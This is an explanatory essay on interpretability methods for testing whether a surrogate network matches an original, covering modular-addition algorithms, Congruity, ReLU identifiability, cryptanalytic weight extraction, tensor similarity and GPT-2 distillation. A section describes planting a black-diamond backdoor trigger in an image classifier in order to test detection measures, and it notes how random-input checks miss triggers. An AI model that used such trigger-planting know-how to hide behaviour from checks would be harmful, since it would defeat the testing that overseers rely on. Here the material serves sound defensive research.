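*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, meaning a template that fixes the steps but not how to carry them out. For example, breadth-first search visits a node's neighbours and then their neighbours, whichever data structure the programmer uses to keep track of them.

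Their template is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The theorem can't split a prime modulus such as 59, but a neuron of a given frequency still narrows the possibilities by responding to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. A few frequencies together identify one answer, and the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

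McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers of both kinds and on plain MLPs, with up to four layers. They could usually replace the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy. The most informative result is for modulus 66, which is not prime. Every architecture tended to learn frequencies that divide the numbers into exact groups, as in the theorem. However, deeper transformers differed from deeper MLPs in their later layers, where the transformers needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b.

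In a later paper they make a stronger claim, that the two kinds of transformer also have nearly the same internal geometry. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, model the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

where f is the frequency and n the modulus. If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two positions on the circle, and these sums fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive both positions separately, and the data form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of the torus.

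They applied this to the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues published. For a group of neurons with the same frequency, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in both networks, and both showed the disc of the pizza algorithm. An MLP that receives the two inputs side by side formed a torus instead. From hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock circuit doesn't occur naturally as Zhong and colleagues described it, with the attention layer adding the two angles. Some neurons in the learned-attention transformers contain a clock-like term, though, which they attributed to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

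Their own comparisons show more variation between architectures than that conclusion suggests. They measured the differences with maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. When they compared which inputs activate each neuron most, the two kinds of transformer were about 0.03 apart, while the MLP with side-by-side inputs was 0.17 to 0.29 from the others. When they compared gradient symmetricity, the two transformers were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.24 to 1.35 for that MLP. The transformers overlap on this second measure, and it can't classify every network, but their distributions clearly differ.

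The verdict therefore depends on the level of description:

| Level | What the analyst compares | Clock and pizza transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether both add modulo 59 | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Whether both narrow down the answer with a few frequencies | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| First-layer geometry | Whether the inputs to the neurons form a disc or a torus | Nearly the same, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
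| Logits | Whether confidence depends on a − b | Typically different, according to Zhong and colleagues |

The comparison could be more detailed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines how the MLP layer doubles the angle, a step that Zhong and colleagues checked only by listing its outputs for all inputs. Two pizza networks could match in every row of the table and still double the angle differently.

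Part of the dispute is factual, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues seem to have the better evidence about the first layer. The rest is about which differences matter, and for a surrogate that should depend on its intended use.

Treating the two transformers as one case is fine for a general account of how networks add. But using a clock-like surrogate to predict the effect of removing a circle from a pizza-like original will give wrong answers for some pairs of numbers.

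### Congruity

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that an analyst has to fix a level of description. If agreement at *some* level were enough for equivalence, any two networks with the same outputs would be equivalent, because an analyst can describe both as a single step from input to output.

Their own criterion is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate the answer with a score called Congruity, which doesn't require anyone to work out what the algorithm is. For two networks F and G, the procedure is:

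1. Create two variants of F by changing parts that don't matter for the task, and two variants of G in the same way.
2. Record the activations of all four variants on the same inputs.
3. Check whether a variant of F is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of G. If so, add 1 to a running total s.
4. Do the same for a variant of G, then repeat everything n times.

The distance between two variants is the error that remains after the best linear map from one set of activations to the other, with a limit on how much the map can stretch them. Sun and Toneva take the larger of the errors in the two directions. The score is

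Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If siblings are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If the two families are indistinguishable, siblings are closer about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and if siblings are closer in 13 of them, the score is 0.7.

Comparing variants can reveal differences that comparing activations misses. The two exclusive-or networks have identical activations, but h₃ is dispensable in one and h₁ in the other, so the differences among one network's variants would not match those among the other's.

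### Tests on known and partly known algorithms

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count repeats.

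Sun and Toneva compiled each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants of it, with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer. They trained each variant as a new network to respond to swapped activations as the compiled transformer does, rather than editing unused parts. All the variants reached at least 96% accuracy.

Networks that used the same algorithm had high Congruity. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. The score therefore reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches, even though the variants differed a lot in size.

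The other test used the indirect-object task and models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, whose circuits for the task differ somewhat. Sun and Toneva made 10 variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its circuit with those heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families.

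This agrees with the earlier circuit studies, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, vocabulary and position encoding. Any of these differences could also explain the result by making activations harder to map from one family to the other. Two pairs broke the pattern with raised scores, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, though they suggest that similar name movers might be responsible.

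### Weak points of the score

Using congruity requires some prior knowledge of the circuit. Sun and Toneva reply that the analyst only needs to find components that are individually unimportant, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. But backup heads look unimportant as long as the regular heads work, so patching all the "unimportant" heads at once may change the mechanism. And if a network has many valid circuits, the choice of circuit determines which parts the analyst is allowed to alter.

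That choice also sets the level of description, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. Small changes produce nearly identical siblings, so almost any other network will look different. Larger changes make each family more varied, so families are more likely to overlap. Two analysts could therefore get different scores for the same original and surrogate without either making a mistake.

The formula is also flawed because it adds the two directions before comparing the total with 1. Suppose the original's variants lie close together and the surrogate's are scattered widely around them. The original's variants are then always closest to their siblings, while the surrogate's never are. This makes s/n equal to 1, a perfect score, even though the two families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two directions separately would make the problem visible.

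Linear maps can miss a match, as rotations can, though Sun and Toneva allow other distances in their theory. They also prove bounds relating the distance between activations to the equivalence of interpretations. The upper bound becomes looser as a description covers a wider variety of networks, so similar activations are weakest as evidence for very abstract algorithms, such as the approximate remainder theorem.

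A middling score also doesn't mean much by itself. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech, they got 0.48, slightly above the average among the four sorting algorithms. Clock and pizza transformers would be a more informative test than GPT-2 and Pythia because they can share their training data and almost all of their architecture.

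## Whether the function of a network determines its weights

If a network's function determined its weights up to harmless changes, an analyst would only need to establish that the surrogate and the original give the same output on every input. Comparing their circuits or algorithms would be unnecessary. But if different weights can produce the same function, a surrogate whose outputs agree perfectly might still use a different mechanism, so the analyst has to check its internals separately.

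A network is identifiable if known symmetries can turn it into any other network with the same architecture and the same function. For ReLU networks the known symmetries are reordering and rescaling neurons. Whether a network is identifiable depends on its nonlinearity, its shape and sometimes the signs of its weights.

### Tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of a minimal network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons determines its weights, up to reordering and changes of sign. A network is minimal if no smaller version of it computes the same function. The theorem would be false without this condition, because a superfluous neuron can have almost any weights. If a neuron's output weight is 0, its input weights don't affect the function. If two neurons have the same input weights, only the sum of their output weights matters, so output weights of 3 and 5 give the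 same function as 1 and 7.

In 1994, Charles Fefferman gave conditions under which the outputs of a deeper tanh network determine the whole network, including its architecture. For two tanh networks that meet these conditions, exact agreement on every input would therefore be enough to show that they match. Most modern networks use other nonlinearities, though.

### Creases in ReLU networks

The weights of a ReLU network are harder to determine from its function because each neuron outputs exactly zero over a large region of inputs, where changes in the signal it receives have no effect on its output. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 that the function still contains a lot of information about the network. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron produces a crease in the output along a straight line. A second-layer neuron's crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer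 crease, because the signal it receives changes slope there. The bends therefore show which neurons come first and how strongly they connect to later ones.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) restates the theorem with its conditions. Within some region of inputs, the creases of any two neurons in neighbouring layers must cross, and every crease must change the slope of the output. If two networks of the same architecture meet these conditions and compute the same function, their hidden layers are the same up to reordering and rescaling, except that the creases of the last hidden layer don't determine on which side each neuron is active.

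This exception can matter, as two small networks show:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The two networks compute the same function (for inputs of 3 and 1, both give 4), but each neuron in the first is active exactly when its counterpart in the second is inactive. The functions match only by coincidence. Multiplying x₁ by 1.01 in the first neuron of each network makes them differ.

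### A hidden symmetry

Some exceptions don't depend on a coincidence. A hidden symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that preserves its function but isn't a reordering or a rescaling. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe a simple kind in networks with two hidden layers. (They count the output layer as the third.) It involves biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. Take the network

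ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

The outer neuron stays off unless x₁ is greater than 1, so it doesn't matter exactly where below 1 the first inner neuron switches on. One can shift that point by changing the inner bias and then correct for the shift in the outer bias:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t)

This is the same function for every t ≥ −1. With inputs of 3 and 1, for example, t = 0 gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and t = 0.5 gives 3.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 1. Since t has no upper limit, a surrogate can match the original on every input and still have biases arbitrarily far from the original's. Reordering and rescaling cannot remove this difference.

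Gegenfurtner and colleagues found another hidden symmetry for the case where the second hidden layer has only one neuron. It turns the same network into

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1)

For inputs of 3 and 1, this gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, as before, and the two functions agree on all other inputs too.

The first of these changes seems harmless, because setting either inner neuron to zero, or patching in its value from another input, has the same effect whatever t is. The second change alters the effect of an intervention. With inputs of 3 and 1, setting the second inner neuron to zero raises the original network's output from 1 to 2 but leaves the altered network's output at 1, because the altered network's first neuron has already subtracted x₂. On the interventions view, the original and altered networks have different mechanisms, even though they have the same architecture and give the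 same output for every input.

### How common the exceptions are

For many networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out exactly which ones are identifiable. Their theorem requires a first hidden layer of at least two neurons that is no wider than the input. It also requires generic parameters, meaning parameters that avoid exact coincidences, as almost all randomly drawn ones do. Under these conditions, only the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases matter. Any of three patterns makes the network non-identifiable:

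| Signs in the second hidden layer | Effect | Example of what can change |
|---|---|---|
| Some neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias | It never switches on | Its output weights |
| Some neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias | It never switches off, so it acts as a linear function | Its bias, if the output bias compensates |
| Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all other weights and biases are negative | Nobody can see from the output where that first-layer neuron switches on | The point where it switches on |

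Anyone who has the original network can check these signs directly. If positive and negative signs are equally likely, the theorem implies that about 53% of networks with two neurons in each hidden layer are identifiable, and 99.98% of those with 16.

Training doesn't choose signs at random, however, and some neurons in trained networks are always off or always on. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) tested part of their method on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They excluded such neurons, which seem to have been only 2 of the 512 in the last four hidden layers. Strictly speaking, even one such neuron makes a network non-identifiable, so it seems more useful to ask which neurons the function determines than whether it determines all of them.

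For deeper networks, Grillo and Montúfar prove that almost every ReLU architecture, namely any whose input and hidden layers each contain at least two units, has some identifiable networks. Each such architecture has a region of parameter settings in which every network is identifiable, and a network in that region stays there under small enough changes to its parameters. Earlier theorems of this kind required layers that never get wider from one to the next, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input. The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. The theorem doesn't give the size of the region, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether a particular trained network lies inside.

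The same architectures can have regions where identifiability fails, even for minimal networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct such networks with at least two hidden layers, at least two outputs and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Two of those neurons are active for every output the previous layer can produce, so together they act as a linear function. One can mix their input weights with an invertible 2×2 matrix close to the identity and undo the mixing in their output weights. The value and output matrices of an attention head can be changed in the same way. These networks have no superfluous neurons, so Sussmann's condition for tanh networks isn't sufficient for identifiability in deep ReLU networks.

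Grillo and Montúfar also give an example in which the function doesn't determine the order of the layers. Its output has three creases that meet at a point. Three networks compute this function, and each produces a different crease in its first hidden layer and the other two in its second. The example requires exact coincidences among the weights. With generic parameters, the way creases bend shows which one comes from the earlier layer.

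That result implies that every architecture with at least two units in each layer has a region of networks whose functions no shallower network with generic parameters can compute, however wide it is. A student with fewer layers than such a teacher can only approximate it, unless the student's weights happen to satisfy an exact relationship.

A network may not be identifiable even if each of its parts is. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable but the three together are not. This calls for caution about transformers, because the theorem that Tran and colleagues restate covers only the symmetries of a single attention layer. A stack of such layers with MLP layers between them could have others.

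### How parameter-recovery studies check success

Researchers who extract a network's parameters from its outputs usually report how closely both the function and the weights match. For the function, many use a definition from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

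Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest error the analyst tolerates, and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. For example, if ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the outputs must be within 0.001 of each other on at least 99% of inputs.

To estimate ε for δ = 10⁻⁹, Carlini and colleagues drew a billion random inputs and took the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. This is a demanding test by ordinary standards, but it doesn't quite establish the claim. If the networks disagree on exactly one input in a billion, a billion random draws will miss every such input about 37% of the time.

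Random inputs are also a poor way to look for a backdoor. Suppose a trigger requires 20 particular pixels to be in the darkest tenth of their range. If pixel values are random and independent, only one image in 10²⁰ contains the trigger. A surrogate could lack the original's backdoor, or have one of its own, and still pass easily.

Setting δ to 0 would rule this out, because the error must then be at most ε on every input in S. But computing the smallest such ε is NP-hard, even approximately, so Carlini and colleagues use the weights to find an upper bound on it. They reorder and rescale the recovered neurons to match the original's, then compare each original parameter with its recovered counterpart. They report the largest difference and derive the bound on output error from the same comparison.

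The reasoning behind such a limit goes layer by layer. Suppose the input to a layer is wrong by at most e and has length at most H. Let a be the most that the original's weight matrix can stretch a vector, d the most that the difference between the two matrices can stretch one, and β the length of the difference between the biases. The layer's output is then wrong by at most

a·e + d·H + β

ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so this limit also applies to the error entering the next layer. The formula in the paper leaves out the effect of wrong weights when the input is exact, presumably by mistake. For very small networks, Carlini and colleagues could also calculate the largest output error almost exactly with an optimisation program.

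The table shows results for some of the larger networks in this study and in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A PReLU neuron multiplies negative values by a small learned slope instead of setting them to zero.

| Study | Hidden layers | Parameters | Largest weight error | Limit on output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 128 | 100,480 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
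| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 40 and 20 | 4,020 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 60 | 47,221 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 20 and 20 | 4,421 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Errors this small are about the strongest evidence possible that a surrogate of this kind matches the original. They limit the output error even on untested inputs, and they leave very little room for a different mechanism. But the networks are tiny. Even the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has more than 600 times as many parameters as the largest network in the table.

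Accuracy also varies in ways that Chen and colleagues can't yet explain. They recovered the weights of one network with 4,191 parameters only to within 2 × 10⁻⁴, an error about 15,000 times larger than for the network of similar size in the table. The step that refines the recovered weights often failed for networks with two hidden layers and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a standard digit image. They saw the same problem in large ReLU networks.

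Carlini and colleagues found some networks whose outputs differed by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on a billion random inputs, but whose weights they couldn't align. They suspected that ReLU networks have more symmetries than reordering and rescaling, and the 2026 theorems confirm that they do. But these particular failures could have had other causes. Carlini and colleagues paired neurons with a greedy algorithm, which can miss a good match, and some neurons may hardly ever have affected the output.

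More recently, Ito and colleagues recovered trained image classifiers under harder conditions, where the original returned only its top label, such as "dog" or "cat". These classifiers had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The method recovered every neuron except those that never, or almost never, switch on. The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

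This result is impressive but much weaker evidence of a match than the figures in the table. Labels alone don't determine a classifier's logits, because adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, leaves the labels unchanged. A disagreement rate of up to 2% is also millions of times larger than one in a billion. The test inputs were Gaussian noise, so the 98% doesn't directly show how often the networks agree on real images.

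### Nearly equal functions

The theorems assume that two functions are exactly equal on the whole domain, which can't be established by testing a finite number of inputs. Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive a fast algorithm that decides whether two functions are equal for the networks in their theorem, but most surrogates are only approximate, and for those it would return "not equal".

It would help if nearly equal functions at least implied nearly equal weights, but they don't. Consider these two networks, which have the same architecture:

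ReLU(x + 0.001) − ReLU(x)

1000·ReLU(x + 0.000001) − 1000·ReLU(x)

Both outputs lie between 0 and 0.001 for every x, so the two functions never differ by more than 0.001. But the output weights are 1 and −1 in one network and 1000 and −1000 in the other. Adding such a pair of neurons to a much larger network would hardly change its outputs.

Weights that match closely enough guarantee similar outputs, as the layer-by-layer limit shows. But a small output error by itself is only weak evidence that the weights match.

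### Comparing functions through tensors

For one class of networks, an analyst can compare whole functions without any test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues study networks that multiply signals together where ordinary networks would apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The basic unit is the bilinear layer:

y = D((L x̃) ⊙ (R x̃))

Here x̃ is the input with an extra entry of 1 for the biases, and L, R and D are weight matrices. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the input, one from L and one from R, and multiplies them (⊙ stands for this entry-by-entry product). D then combines the hidden units into outputs. Multiplying everything out gives

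yₖ = Σ over i and j of Aₖᵢⱼ x̃ᵢ x̃ⱼ, where Aₖᵢⱼ = Σ over h of Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

The numbers Aₖᵢⱼ form a tensor, here a stack of matrices with one for each output. Because each number is a sum over the hidden units h, reordering or rescaling those units doesn't change the tensor.

Different tensors can still give the same function, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal. A hidden unit that takes x₁ from L and x₂ from R produces the matrix on the left, and one that takes them the other way round produces the matrix in the middle:

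| | From x₁·x₂ | From x₂·x₁ | After symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Second row | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, 0 |

The first two matrices both compute the product of x₁ and x₂, but their cosine similarity is 0. Symmetrisation replaces each entry with the average of itself and its mirror image across the diagonal, which turns both matrices into the one on the right. For functions of higher degree, symmetrisation averages each entry over every ordering of its input indices.

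After symmetrisation, each function has exactly one tensor. In the quadratic case, the coefficient of x₁² fixes the entry A₁₁, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ fixes the sum A₁₂ + A₂₁, which symmetrisation divides equally between the two entries.

Tensor similarity is a cosine between two tensors A and B:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, M B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

where ‖A‖ = √⟨A, M A⟩ and ‖B‖ is defined in the same way. The brackets stand for the sum of entry-by-entry products, and M symmetrises the tensors and sets how much each part of them counts. As with any cosine, a score of 1 means that one symmetrised tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Since each symmetrised tensor belongs to one function, the functions must then be equal up to a positive factor. A surrogate whose logits are all twice as large as the original's scores 1, for example. It always picks the same label, though with greater confidence.

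Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose M so that the score also has a meaning in terms of outputs:

sim = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E‖f(x)‖² · E‖g(x)‖²)

The averages are over inputs whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula gives these averages exactly from the weights, without sampling.

Suppose the original computes x₁x₂ and the surrogate computes x₁x₂ + 0.5·x₃x₄. If x₃ is 0 in all the test data, their outputs on that data are identical. But their tensor similarity is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, because it compares them over Gaussian inputs, where x₃ varies as much as any other entry.

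The complete tensor for a network with many layers would be far too large to store, so the method computes the score layer by layer without constructing the full tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it to compare 101 checkpoints from the training of a two-layer language model with attention but no MLP layers. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct stages, while weight cosine and comparisons of outputs mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

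### The backdoor test

The image classifier with the black-diamond backdoor is a network of this type, with a single bilinear layer. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first trained it normally on photographs of house numbers. They then continued training after adding the diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The resulting model classified 96% of images with a diamond as 9 and still classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

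They compared checkpoints from before and after the backdoor training. Their summary figure, Δ, is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods. A high Δ means the similarity measure detects a clear change.

| Measure | Δ |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
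| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond give the clearest signal, but this test requires already knowing the trigger. Of the measures that don't require this, tensor similarity for the digit 9 does best. An analyst can compute it for each digit, so the scores also show which output has changed.

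The measures may use the 0-to-1 range differently, so differences in Δ should be interpreted with care. The comparison is also unusually favorable to weight cosine, because both sets of checkpoints come from one training run and their neurons stay in roughly the same order. This would not be true of a surrogate trained from scratch.

Another experiment makes it less likely that tensor similarity only reflects further training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and later put them back. The similarity score for the output "9" separated the stages with 9s from those without. A control stage, in which training continued on all ten digits, fell in the same group as the other stages with 9s.

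### Limits of tensor similarity

Tensor similarity doesn't apply to standard transformers because it requires every layer to be a polynomial, which rules out ReLU, GELU and softmax attention. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replace softmax attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, and they cite evidence that such models can perform about as well as ordinary ones. But an analyst checking a surrogate of an existing transformer can't change the original's architecture.

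Scores below 1 also depend on the choice of Gaussian inputs, which don't resemble photographs or text. If the original computes x₁x₂ and the surrogate computes x₁x₂ + 0.1·x₃x₄, the similarity is 0.995, but on an input where x₃ and x₄ are both 20, their outputs differ by 40. Two networks can also get a low score because of differences that wouldn't appear on any realistic input.

Even a score of exactly 1 doesn't show that two networks have the same mechanism. One bilinear layer can compute x₁x₂ with a single hidden unit. Another can use two hidden units, each of which squares a weighted sum:

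x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For inputs of 3 and 1, the second layer computes 4 − 1 = 3. The two layers have the same symmetrised tensor, so their similarity is 1. But ablating the first layer's only hidden unit gives an output of 0, whereas ablating one of the second layer's two units gives 4 or −1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues would not count this as a flaw, because they want a score that ignores whether a computation takes place in one neuron or several. That is sensible for a measure of functional equality. But they also say the measure verifies that two networks have "identical internal logic", which their theorem doesn't support. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a hidden unit is removed still has to compare the units themselves.

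## Whether a high similarity score shows a shared mechanism

Comparing two networks unit by unit is slow, and large models have too many units to compare by hand. Many researchers therefore reduce the comparison to a single score and treat a value close to 1 as evidence that the networks work alike. Calculating the score takes little compute, and researchers can use it even when the student and teacher have different depths.

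GPT-2 small and its student DistilGPT-2 are a good test of whether a high similarity score shows a shared mechanism, because two studies scored the pair in different ways and also examined what the attention heads do. On the indirect-object task, the scores are high, but the student doesn't share the teacher's mechanism.

### A score based on influence

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, first compared the two models by hand on number sequences. Each prompt places consecutive numbers among filler words ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2."), and the model must predict the next number. They looked for the components that matter in each model, inferred each head's role from where it attends, and paired heads with the same role. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

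| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Teacher's loss without it | Student's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | – |
| Detect numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move numbers to the end | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

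Each loss is a share of that model's own logit difference. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student relies more heavily on fewer parts and lacks backups. The percentages exaggerate the contrast a little, because the student starts with a logit difference of 3.75 and the teacher with 6.11. Without the head that moves numbers, the logit difference falls by about 2.7 in the student and 2.5 in the teacher. The gap is wider for the other two pairs (3.3 against 2.0, and 2.9 against 2.1), so the conclusion still seems right.

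They then automated the comparison. Their score starts with the influence of each head and MLP layer, which is the fall in logit difference when it is ablated, divided by the largest such fall in the same model:

I(c) = max(0, fall without c) / largest fall without any one component

Next, every teacher component gets the most similar student component of the same kind as its partner, and several teacher components may share one partner. For heads, the similarity S is the cosine between their activations, averaged over all prompts. For MLP layers, it is the average absolute cosine between the three directions in which each layer's activations vary most. The alignment score is

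A = average over pairs of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where I_T and I_S are the influences of the teacher's component and its partner. A pair counts fully only if its two members have similar activations and matter equally for the task.

To test the score, Haskins and Adams added random noise to the student's activations on number sequences. As they increased the noise, the score fell and then levelled off at about 0.2, so it does respond to damage. But the noise damages the whole student, and the worrying case is a student that has lost only one mechanism.

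### CKA, layer by layer

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Nabeelah Faumi and Deshan Sumanathilaka compared the same two models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Wadhwa and colleagues used this score to train a student's heads to resemble its teacher's. CKA compares relations between inputs rather than comparing activations axis by axis.

Let X be a matrix with one row of activations per input, after subtracting each column's mean, and let Y be the same for the other network. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the dot product of every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables:

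CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Rotating a network's activations or reordering its neurons doesn't change its table. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a version of the similarity score that corrects for bias from a limited number of inputs. They ran both models on 1,000 short children's stories and averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens in a story.

Since the student has 6 layers and the teacher has 12, their layers were paired in two ways. Same-index matching compares the student's layer 5 with the teacher's layer 5. Proportional matching compares layers at the same relative depth, so the student's layer 5 is paired with the teacher's layer 11.

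| Depth in the student | CKA, same-index | CKA, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |
| Overall mean | 0.752 | 0.921 |

The proportional scores suggest that the student goes through much the same stages as the teacher in fewer steps, which is how Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret them. Same-index scores alone might lead an analyst to think that the student's last layers do something entirely different from the teacher's. Proportional matching seems fairer for a student with half the layers. Because the choice of pairing can change the conclusion, a single CKA value for two networks means little without the pairing of layers that produced it.

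### One circuit lost and one kept

The two studies' main scores for this pair are almost the same, 0.918 and 0.921. The table lists them with the results for two tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 41.

| | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CKA, proportional | 0.921 | 0.921 |
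| Influence-based alignment | 0.918 | Not measured |
| Teacher's accuracy | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Student's accuracy | 35.2% | 87.3% |
| Fate of the teacher's key heads | No student head does the name movers' job | A head in layer 4 attends like the teacher's head in layer 9 |

On the indirect-object task, the student does worse than guessing between the two names. Its average logit difference is −0.467, compared with 2.942 for the teacher, so it tends to give the repeated name a higher logit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names that appear more often, but they did not test this.

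They also looked for a student counterpart to each of the teacher's name movers. The attention patterns of one candidate, head 6 in layer 1, correlated at 0.65 with those of a name mover in layer 10. But a name mover has to attend more to the indirect object than to the repeated name. This candidate did the reverse, and none of the other candidates preserved the preference either. Haskins and Adams, who also found that the student fails the task, paired the main name mover with a different student head and called the match loose.

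The greater-than mechanism was preserved much better. The student gives later years a total probability of 0.750, compared with the teacher's 0.855. A comparison head in the teacher (layer 9, head 1) attends to the starting year. The student's head 1 in layer 4 has nearly the same attention pattern (average correlation 0.945) and is one of the largest contributors to the answer. Patching two early heads that encode the year also had similar effects in both models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they did not verify the whole chain from these heads to the output, so it is safer to say that the mechanism largely survived than that the student copied it exactly.

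The CKA of 0.921 can't distinguish the two outcomes because it was measured on children's stories and is the same for every task. The influence-based score uses the task's own prompts, but it still did not reveal the failure. It also gave 0.940 for sequences of number words ("four, five, six"), where the student's average logit difference is −1.64 and the teacher's is 3.81. A simple accuracy test was enough to show a problem in both cases.

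### Why the scores stay high

A high score can hide a difference in mechanism, partly because it is an average. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so the influence-based score averages over 156 teacher components. Despite its purpose, the formula doesn't give influential components more weight. Suppose only five of them matter for a task, with an influence of 1 each, and their partners in the student have no influence. These five pairs add nothing to the score. If the other 151 pairs agree in influence and have a similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 151/156, or 0.92. The student could even do the task with a component that isn't paired with any teacher component, since the score ignores such components. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured how much of the actual 0.918 comes from unimportant components.

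Dividing each component's influence by the model's maximum also hides differences in absolute size. The most influential component always gets a value of 1, even in a model that can't do the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the largest direct contribution of any student layer to the right name was about 160 times smaller than the teacher's, and this scaling would remove a gap like this.

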